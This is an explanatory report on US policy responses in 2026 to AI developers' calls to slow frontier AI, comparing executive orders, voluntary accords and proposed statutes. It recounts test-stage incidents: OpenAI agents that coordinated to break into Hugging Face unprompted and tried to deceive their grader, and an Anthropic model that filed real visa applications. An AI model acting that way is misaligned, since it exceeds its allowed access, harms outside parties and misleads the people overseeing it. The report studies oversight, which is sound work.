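# How governments have answered AI developers' calls to slow down: executive orders and statutes compared

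## What the developers asked for, and the means governments have to answer

Only a few companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In 2026 two of the leaders, Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), asked the United States to put binding rules on their own work. By September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the whole industry to slow down and governments to help. He and others call this pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up.

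A government that responds to AI developers' requests for help in slowing the technology has to choose a legal instrument and decide how much to demand. The requests differ on both points, and on whether the developers want a slowdown now or only the means to bring one about later.

### Two instruments and three degrees of demand

An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It rests on powers the president already has, so a president can issue one without waiting for Congress, and a later president can revoke it. A statute is a law passed by Congress or a state legislature. It can bind private companies, and it stays in force until the legislature amends or repeals it, a court strikes it down, or it expires. Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law on the same subject.

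How much a government demands is a separate choice. The lightest demand is a voluntary commitment, a company's public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own if broken. A president can ask for such promises and organise them through an executive order. A reporting and audit law goes further by requiring developers to publish safety plans, report incidents or submit to outside audits, but they still decide whether to release a model. Under licensing, a developer may not train or release a model until a public authority has approved it. A new licensing requirement would ordinarily need a statute.

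Much of the argument in 2026 is about a power to block models, which falls between an audit law and a licence. The developer needs no permission to go ahead, but the authority may block the model. If the agency does nothing, the model goes ahead, whereas under a licence it could not proceed until the agency approved it. This difference is large for an agency with few staff and many models to examine.

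### June: mandatory testing, and who may refuse a release

For several years, Anthropic asked legislators for little more than transparency. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody could say exactly what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law would probably have produced paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore backed laws in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. Amodei says the situation changed with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose cyber capabilities convinced him that frontier models could disrupt the financial sector and critical infrastructure.

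In June 2026 Amodei asked for "more serious and binding regulation of AI", modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test any model above a compute threshold (a set amount of training computation). The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. It would look for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If it found an unacceptable risk, the government could "block or deter deployment". Amodei wanted this power limited to the four risks, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Developers would also have to protect their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

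This would let a government stop one dangerous release at a time. It would not slow the whole field, and Amodei did not yet ask for that. He thought tougher measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aeroplanes, but he advised against legislating for that in advance. Anthropic said it was releasing a legislative proposal with the essay and promised substantial funding for its policy work. President Trump had by then signed an executive order on advanced AI. Amodei welcomed it as an incremental step, but Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted it to go further and require the testing.

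About a week earlier, on June 2, OpenAI had published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which also calls for mandatory evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already tests models in partnership with developers, would examine the models and recommend safeguards, but the plan explicitly withholds the power "to approve or block deployments". The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also proposed yearly independent audits, with enforceable consequences for companies that broke the rules. It wanted Congress to preempt state laws on the same risks once such a federal framework existed.

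In June both companies accepted compulsory testing but disagreed over who may refuse approval. OpenAI argues, partly on practical grounds, that a young institution needs staff, computing facilities and credibility before it takes on heavier duties. The company would also rather have several sources of expertise than a "single institutional gatekeeper". Amodei shares some of the worry and mentions the argument, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs.

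That is a good reason to delay a veto, but a much weaker reason never to have one. Even if CAISI became expert enough to establish that a model poses a severe risk, the blueprint would still leave the decision to the company with the most to gain from releasing it. The main restraints would be publicity and the threat of later liability.

OpenAI held that democratic processes should decide how fast AI advances, rather than any single laboratory or company. CAISI would supply the information for that decision. In June, the company was asking for better ways to judge the pace, and it left open what a government would do with that judgement.

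### July: a break-in and a letter

In July OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model on exercises in exploiting software weaknesses. Copies of the model, working as agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own), began to communicate with one another and together broke into Hugging Face, an outside company whose platform hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to attack it. They also tried to deceive the automatic grader scoring their work. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, which is hostile to Amodei's proposals, agree on this outline.

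No one was hurt, and Amodei called the economic damage minimal. He took the incident seriously because he thought such conduct would be catastrophic in a more capable group of agents with the same disposition. He wrote that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident does not establish that forecast, but it does show that agents under test at OpenAI, a leading laboratory, attacked an outsider without being told to. Anthropic also disclosed on September 9 its fourth case of a model hacking outside systems during testing, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

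The power to block a release, which Amodei requested in June, would not have let a government prevent this incident, because OpenAI had not released the model. Any rule meant to prevent a repetition has to apply earlier, while a company's staff are training and testing a model. This legal point probably matters more for the design of a law than the botnet forecast does.

On July 28 a group of AI company employees published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and they asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop them. The letter commits no company to anything, and the passages quoted here request the means to slow down later rather than an immediate slowdown.

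Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the political situation might explain it. Over the previous two months, the Trump administration had restricted some frontier models and selectively released others, with few published rules. Anthropic had suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. The signatories were therefore writing to a government that had just shown it could delay an individual company's model, but that lacked the tools to hold every company to a common pace.

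Much of the concern about pace comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, and those successors can then do even more of it. In its full form, AI systems would build each new generation without human involvement, and progress might move faster than people's ability to understand or control the results.

Fist, Khan and colleagues examined the letter's claims in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a paper for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but thought it less clear how much this would accelerate capabilities or how severe the risks would be. They were not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, and they worried, among other things, that governments would do it badly.

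Fist and colleagues still favoured preparing. Under their preferred form of pacing, a government would first specify the thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company's systems crossed one, the government would give the company incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI faster. They argue that without preparation, this option will not exist when a government wants it. They also think an unprepared public might react to disruption with cruder measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. Their argument is the strongest for the letter's modest request because it holds even for a reader who doubts that a slowdown will ever be necessary.

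### September: OpenAI's call for national rules

On September 9, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He asked Congress to enact "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" before the session ended in December. The framework would include common testing and independent-assessment requirements, stronger cybersecurity, clear incident-reporting rules, and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. Developers would also have to monitor their models for misalignment, meaning conduct that violates human intent or established limits, and promptly notify in writing any organisation whose security their models had circumvented.

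Some reports overstated OpenAI's request. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed mandatory alignment evaluations before deployment among the measures OpenAI wanted Congress to impose. But Lehane described such a requirement as one OpenAI had adopted for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, before wider use inside the company.

NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* presented the call as a reversal for a company that had resisted regulation. That is fair for state regulation, because OpenAI had opposed separate state rules and now endorsed four California bills, some of which it had lobbied against. Lehane said the company had reconsidered some of them because of the recent jump in capabilities. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of the four bills the same week, on independent evaluation and on standards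 for AI auditors. "Reversal" is too strong a word for OpenAI's September position on national rules, because the June blueprint had already called for compulsory evaluation.

The proposals did change in two ways between June and September. The blueprint called for companies to report incidents involving deployed models, while Lehane's notice requirement covers models in development or evaluation, the stage at which the Hugging Face break-in happened. He also asked governments to set shared safety bars for "when and how development should slow or stop".

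He did not say who would enforce such a bar. On the federal framework, he referred readers back to the blueprint, in which CAISI has no power to block a release. OpenAI's promise to slow or stop work on any system it cannot sufficiently safeguard rests on its own preparedness framework, which is an internal policy. A law under which the government sets the bar and each company applies it to itself would be a reporting and audit law. It would still have some value, especially if it punished companies for misreporting their results.

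OpenAI committed on its own to strengthening the monitoring and isolation of its models and developing a system for reporting serious misalignment incidents. It also offered to work on common standards with other laboratories, with or without government support. It wanted the rules immediately, but a slowdown only if a model failed to meet them.

### September: Amodei's three steps

Three days later Amodei asked for the slowdown itself, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He cited the Hugging Face incident and his belief that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because AI was helping to build AI. Lehane had been more guarded, saying that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement was not happening, though agents could already do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. The two accounts are compatible,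 since Amodei described a process that was starting and Lehane denied only that it had become fully autonomous.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense then, because researchers could have done little with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for alignment risks was like doing human psychology on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

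The argument assumes that the time would be used well and that faults in today's models help predict faults in future ones. The summer's incidents make the second assumption more plausible than it was in 2023, but they do not show that a year would be enough.

Amodei's plan has three steps, and the government's part grows with each. The first is embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help to assess the training process as well as the finished model. Unlike an auditor who comes once a year and sees what the company has prepared for the visit, an embedded evaluator is there when a training run goes wrong. Amodei pointed to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

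He put this step first because the others depend on it. A company that agrees to slow down falls behind any rival that only pretends to, so each needs a way to know what the others are doing. Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators and asked governments to require them of its competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would accept evaluators too.

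The American Conservative questioned the independence of the likely evaluators. METR, which Amodei named as an example and which investigated the Hugging Face incident, claims to take no money from AI companies. But according to the article, part of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. These ties are a reason for a public authority to decide who qualifies as an evaluator, which can't be achieved by letting companies choose their own assessors or by voluntary pledges. They do not show that METR's findings are wrong.

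In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of that coordination needs government support, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. In the third step, democratic governments would seek to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified. Amodei did not want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States, so he combined this step with restrictions on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

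The Anthropic co-founder wanted both a law and voluntary action. He called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method of pacing, since it covers firms that are unwilling to cooperate. But laws take time, he said in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, so companies should set standards together in the meantime. He added that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress.

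Elon Musk, whose company also builds frontier models, endorsed the essay but reinterpreted its call to slow down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he doubted research would slow but thought companies could withhold new capabilities from public deployment. That would address neither of Amodei's concerns, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face.

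Critics focused on who was asking. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that a commercial race makes the dangers worse but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He observed that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The American Conservative predicted a cartel because heavy rules would burden newcomers, while rich incumbents could afford to comply. NDTV reported that critics close to the White House had made a similar complaint about both companies.

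On cost, Lehane answered that the rules should apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories at the frontier, not to start-ups and small developers. This protects firms only while they stay small, so it does not help a firm trying to catch up with the leaders, which is the kind a cartel would want to keep out. Karpf's objection is strongest against the voluntary parts of the plan, where companies set the limits and choose who checks them. It is much weaker against a statute that an independent authority enforces, and Amodei asked for such a statute in November.

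### November: five principles for a statute

On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, moved from general steps to an outline of legislation. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. As Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) set them out, the five principles are:

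1. Risk assessment. Developers would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as when they release it. They would also report serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
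3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would have to give outside evaluators the employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised voluntarily.
4. A speed limit on full recursive self-improvement. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the period.
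5. Pacing the frontier. Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power.

The second principle closes the gap in the June proposal because it would let a regulator act on a model that is never released. It is still a power to block, so training may begin unless someone objects, and it is not a licence in the strict sense.

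The waiting period in the fourth principle would start automatically each time a company made a large advance, whereas the second and fifth principles slow a company only after an authority has found something wrong. The waiting period is therefore the part of the outline most certain to slow the leaders, but it also depends most on a definition. Somebody has to decide when a model is "much more capable" than the last one, and companies would have an obvious reason to keep each advance just small enough to avoid the wait. The thresholds in the fifth principle raise the same problem. Diario TI noted that Amodei proposed no values for them and left the task to a qualified agency.

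This outline also differs from OpenAI's June blueprint on preemption. OpenAI wanted a federal framework to preempt state laws on the same risks, while Amodei wanted any federal bill to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also insisted that obeying the regulations should not shield a company from civil liability for harm it causes through lack of reasonable care. OpenAI likewise opposed blanket protection from liability in its blueprint.

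Anthropic unilaterally postponed pretraining, the first large-scale stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It also began trying out a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. Diario TI described these measures as experiments that Amodei does not present as permanent commitments. Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the shortest period that he wants the law to impose. This is not necessarily hypocrisy, since a company that waits alone can lose ground to its rivals, while a general rule would delay all of them. Still, it gives some idea of how far a leading developer will go without a law.

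Amodei held that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quoted that line with approval and supported the first three principles, but doubted that they would constrain companies much. A company that wanted to evade a risk-assessment rule could write a report that satisfied the text and revealed little. Leading laboratories already test their models and admit outside testers, so a requirement to test changes little unless a bad result has consequences. Amodei does attach a consequence, the regulator's power to block, but an outline of principles cannot settle what finding would oblige a regulator to use it.

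Thezvi also pressed Amodei to say plainly which reason his opposition to a pause mainly depends on. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A pause that included every relevant country would meet that objection. But he also holds that AI brings great benefits and that companies can build it safely, and those reasons would count against even a universal pause.

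Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported that Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded on the night the essay appeared, writing, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Casar has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently.

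## The case for executive orders and voluntary commitments

President Trump responded to the calls for a slowdown in a mid-September phone call to a technology summit in Los Angeles. He called the warnings about AI "all a hoax". He accepted that "we have to be careful", but said "that doesn't mean we're going to stop an industry", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

His administration took the risks more seriously than that. In June it had issued an executive order on the cyber capabilities of frontier models. At the end of September it signed an accord with six companies, and in October it set up a task force. Under all three, companies manage the risks of their own models, federal officials direct and encourage them, and Congress passes no new law for now.

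### The argument against a new law

Much of the reasoning comes from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs the task force. In a television interview on September 30, he rejected a pause on more advanced models because "super intelligence is a national security issue". (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, regardless of capability, and a September 29 executive order told federal agencies to do the same.) According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he thought it unsound for the United States to back away while other countries kept developing the technology. He later told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. He argued that a country in the lead can deal better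 with the risks, including those nobody has identified yet.

This is a good argument about foreign hackers and foreign models, because whoever has the best models can find and repair weaknesses in software before an attacker uses them. It does not apply to the break-in at Hugging Face, which a longer lead over China would not have prevented. The strength of the argument also depends on how long a mandatory review would take. A licence with no deadline could delay a company by months. OpenAI's June plan would cause much less delay, because a developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline.

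Clayton also holds that the country already has the laws it needs, pointing to consumer protection, product liability and the powers of the Justice Department. Asked about AI products that hack into websites, he said, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection and competition agency, adds that companies may use safety as a reason to lobby for rules that shut out their competitors. Ferguson has opened an investigation of several leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, according to *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5 to organise civil and criminal enforcement. The National Law Review's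 *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that the task force will also advise on legislation that promotes AI "without burdensome regulation".

General liability law doesn't require anyone to predict the danger, since a company that sells a defective product may have to pay for the harm whatever form it takes. Amodei concedes that a detailed law written in 2023 would probably have missed the real risks, which supports the administration's case. But liability works through the fear of paying later, and that fear is weaker when the damage could exceed everything the company owns, or when nobody can trace it to one model.

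Criminal law is harder to apply to the recent incidents. The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into a computer, but the main federal computer-crime statute generally requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

The remaining advantage is speed. Trump withdrew one draft order in May and signed a different one less than two weeks later. Officials can also revise a test when models improve, without waiting for a vote in Congress. This advantage is smaller when a statute lets an agency update the thresholds, as Amodei's November outline would. Speed also has a drawback, as the history of the June order shows.

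### From the May draft to Executive Order 14409

The draft invited developers to give the government access to new models 90 days before public launch. Trump cancelled the signing ceremony a few hours beforehand. He said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and worried that it "could have been a blocker" to the American lead over China. The Washington Times (2026) cites reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, opposed the draft, and that OpenAI supported it. Companies reportedly feared that a long window would delay their products or stop them from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests.

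Those are legitimate concerns, but Congress would have had to weigh them in public. Instead, the review window shrank to 30 days in less than two weeks.

The two periods end at different points. The draft's 90 days ended at public launch, while the signed order's 30 days end when the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", who receive it early and would include operators of critical infrastructure. If those partners had a model for two months before everyone else, the government would see it about as early as under the draft. But the order doesn't require such a gap, so a developer could release the model to the public within days of giving it to partners.

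On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its central part, section 3, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a procedure with other agencies.

The procedure begins with a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. The agencies also set a threshold score on it. The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency with long experience of hacking, decides whether a model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director first consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The Commerce Department, whose testing centre OpenAI wanted to put in charge, has only a consulting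 role.

There are sensible reasons to keep such a test secret, since publishing it could help attackers and let developers train their models specifically to pass it. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is in the right place, and even developers see the assessments only "as appropriate".

Developers can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. They can then work with the government to choose the trusted partners.

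These measures are meant to give defenders a head start. Another section directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order also creates a clearinghouse through which AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. If a new model can find thousands of such flaws, giving only defenders access for a month could prevent a great deal of damage. None of this depends on slowing AI down. The White House fact sheet accompanying the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes the goal as ensuring that "the best and safest tech is deployed rapidly".

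A developer can decline at every step. The order gives officials no power to keep a model off the market, even if they find something alarming during the 30 days. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

That clause means only that section 3 does not create a licensing power, so the Washington Times went too far in describing it as a prohibition on licensing. Section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws, and by early July the administration had used export law to make Anthropic suspend access to a frontier model. A developer that refuses the voluntary review therefore knows that the government could use other laws against it, which probably makes developers more likely to accept than the wording of the invitation alone would.

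### What the agencies delivered by August 1

The clearinghouse was due on July 2. On July 15 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). This group appears to be the clearinghouse, announced about two weeks late.

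The benchmark and the voluntary framework were due on August 1, but the evidence about them is thinner. The blogger Alex Goryachev writes that the framework was final by early August and lists Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as participants. That list is plausible but unconfirmed. He also says the testing window is 30 days before public release, which doesn't match the order, so he may have relied on an imprecise summary.

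There is better evidence from November that testing under the order was at least an active project. An administration official told Bloomberg that officials including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had discussed it at a White House meeting, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. The order does not require anyone to publish the names of participants or covered models, so the public may not be able to tell whether participation is complete or patchy.

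The change may have been modest for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had agreements giving the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, access to major models before and after release. The new elements were the NSA's involvement, the secret threshold and the choice of trusted partners.

### The White House Accord

The June order deals with models nearly ready for release. By September the embarrassing incidents involved models in training and testing, and the administration turned to the companies' internal practices. On September 29 Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the six signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

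The document is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), another law firm's analysis, sets out its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
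3. An independent external auditor who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

On paper, this reaches further than the June order. It covers biological and chemical threats as well as cyberattacks, and applies during training as well as deployment. It also commits the companies to prevent their models from hacking other systems, which is what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face during a test.

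The four layers leave important terms open, including what makes an auditor independent, how much of a company's systems the auditor may see, and what finding would require a company to stop a training run. The auditor need not be an embedded evaluator. The law firms also describe the board committee's role differently. Baker Botts says the committee enforces repairs, while Crowell & Moring mentions only oversight and reports. None of the layers limits how fast capabilities may grow, so the Accord addresses the developers' request for common safety standards but not their request for a slowdown.

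It has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The text allows only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into legislation. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly and set standards, which Crowell & Moring thinks may raise antitrust concerns.

Two months later, on December 3, members of the task force met the signatories, and the White House announced a timetable, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reproduces. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance.

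The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Hiring early makes some sense because auditors need time to learn how a laboratory works, but they cannot audit a company against standards that do not exist. The timetable also does not specify what the standards will contain. In November, Clayton was still working on common standards with the companies and said that more firms might join.

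Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may allow the leading companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises such organisations in finance. Those organisations can fine or expel their members, and they are backed by a federal agency with statutory powers. An AI version without such backing would have much less power over a company that left.

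### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced the task force, which he named the Super Intelligence Force. Its vice chairs are Ferguson; Emil Michael, who leads on technology at the Defense Department; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies.

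The task force's main assignment is a report on the risks and opportunities of AI, due within 120 days. The deadline is February 1, 2027, if counted from the announcement. But the group adopted its charter only at its first formal meeting, on October 15, as *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) first reported. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts from that day, which moves the deadline to about February 12. The charter also allows an extension or a transfer of the work to a government agency.

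The task force's charter limits what its report is likely to recommend. According to the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by the Hindustan Times, officials expect the task force to leave industry with the main role in managing risk. It will look for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. The task force could still conclude that those authorities are inadequate, but nobody has asked it to design a licence or a common pace of development. Stan, citing Bloomberg, notes that the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

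It did assign work. Sacks will lead a study of AI risks by the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Michael heads a committee on incident reporting, Kupor heads one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson heads one on law enforcement, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a separate working group on the Accord.

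The group's first case came from Anthropic, which disclosed in October that a model under test had found a real government form on a State Department website when the practice copy it was supposed to fill in failed to load. Between May and August, the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Hoefer (2026) describes the response in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The task force declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and a few days later put Michael in charge of designing a way to do it. On October 16, NIST, the NSA and CISA published guidance on incidents during training and testing.

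This is the best example of the administration's speed, though the agencies had presumably begun drafting earlier. The guidance is also useful. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits, and it distinguishes this from an ordinary cyberattack, which targets the computer system. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten practices, including strict limits on network access and ways to shut agents down quickly. Under the guidance, developers should also assess the risks before a training run and start or resume it only when the company's leadership is satisfied. That last practice is about as close as the administration has come to pacing, but it is voluntary and the company decides for itself when to be satisfied.

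It is less clear whether reporting will stay voluntary. The task force warned companies in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", and Clayton, who wants the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat", said it was considering mandatory reporting. Michael described progress on national reporting standards at a meeting on November 12, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. IBTimes UK noted after that meeting that the administration had not announced a mandatory requirement. By early December the task force had issued warnings and meeting summaries, but not yet its main report.

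Officials at the November meeting also urged agencies to relax their enforcement policies on cyber incidents for 12 months, which bears on the claim that existing law is enough. Bloomberg, as relayed by Shorouk News, reported that the aim was to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents, a change from the earlier threats of punishment. But Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, says the relief is meant for companies that suffer attacks after AI overwhelms their defences. CNA's report fits Geller's account better, since it mentions infrastructure providers who fear legal consequences if they come forward.

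If Geller is right, the policy is coherent, because the victims get leniency while the developer whose model did the damage stays liable. If the leniency also extends to developers, the administration would weaken the liability it offers as a substitute for new rules.

### The Congressional Research Service's objections

The Congressional Research Service, which prepares analysis for members of Congress, examined the June order five weeks after Trump signed it. Its report, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists earlier detection of vulnerabilities and abuse as a possible benefit of the voluntary review, along with ways the arrangement could fail.

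Major developers may decline to take part. The administration's best answer is that the leading companies have good reasons to cooperate, including early knowledge of the government's concerns and a say in who receives their models first. Six of them signed the Accord, and Clayton hopes more will. These incentives work as long as the most dangerous models belong to a few companies that care about their standing in Washington. Newcomers and companies that expect their models to fail the test have the least reason to volunteer, though officials would most want to examine them.

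The criteria may also be too narrow. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. A model that was unusually good at automating AI research, the capability behind most of the calls for pacing, would not qualify either. The companies' own controls under the Accord fill part of this gap. The president could widen the category with another order but has not done so.

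The review lasts at most thirty days, and a developer may offer less. A month should be enough to run a prepared set of hacking exercises. It may well be too short to discover how groups of agents behave over long tasks, given that Anthropic's model was submitting visa applications between May and August and the public learned of it in October. The administration's answer, as far as it has one, is that other work continues outside the review period, through reporting and the companies' own monitoring.

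The objection about funding is the hardest to answer. The order relies on existing appropriations, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its fiscal year 2027 budget. The Congressional Research Service also found it unclear which agencies would supply the people and technical resources for the benchmark. A president can order an agency to build a testing programme within 60 days, but only Congress can appropriate the money for it. A federal store of sensitive details about the most capable models would also be an attractive target for hackers.

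Two later reports raise doubts about the institutions involved. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found that CISA was missing from the task force, and experts told him this could hamper its work with infrastructure operators. CISA does have a role under the June order and helped to write the October guidance, so the omission may matter less than it seems. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report about the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Even an honest test loses value if companies suspect that political favour affects the result, and because the scheme is voluntary, a company that loses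 confidence in the testers can stop sending them models.

The Congressional Research Service presents Congress with a choice between continuing to rely on voluntary engagement and requiring developers to have certain models tested before release, but it does not recommend a replacement. Democrats will control both chambers from January, shortly before the task force is due to report.

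## The case for reporting and audit laws in the United States

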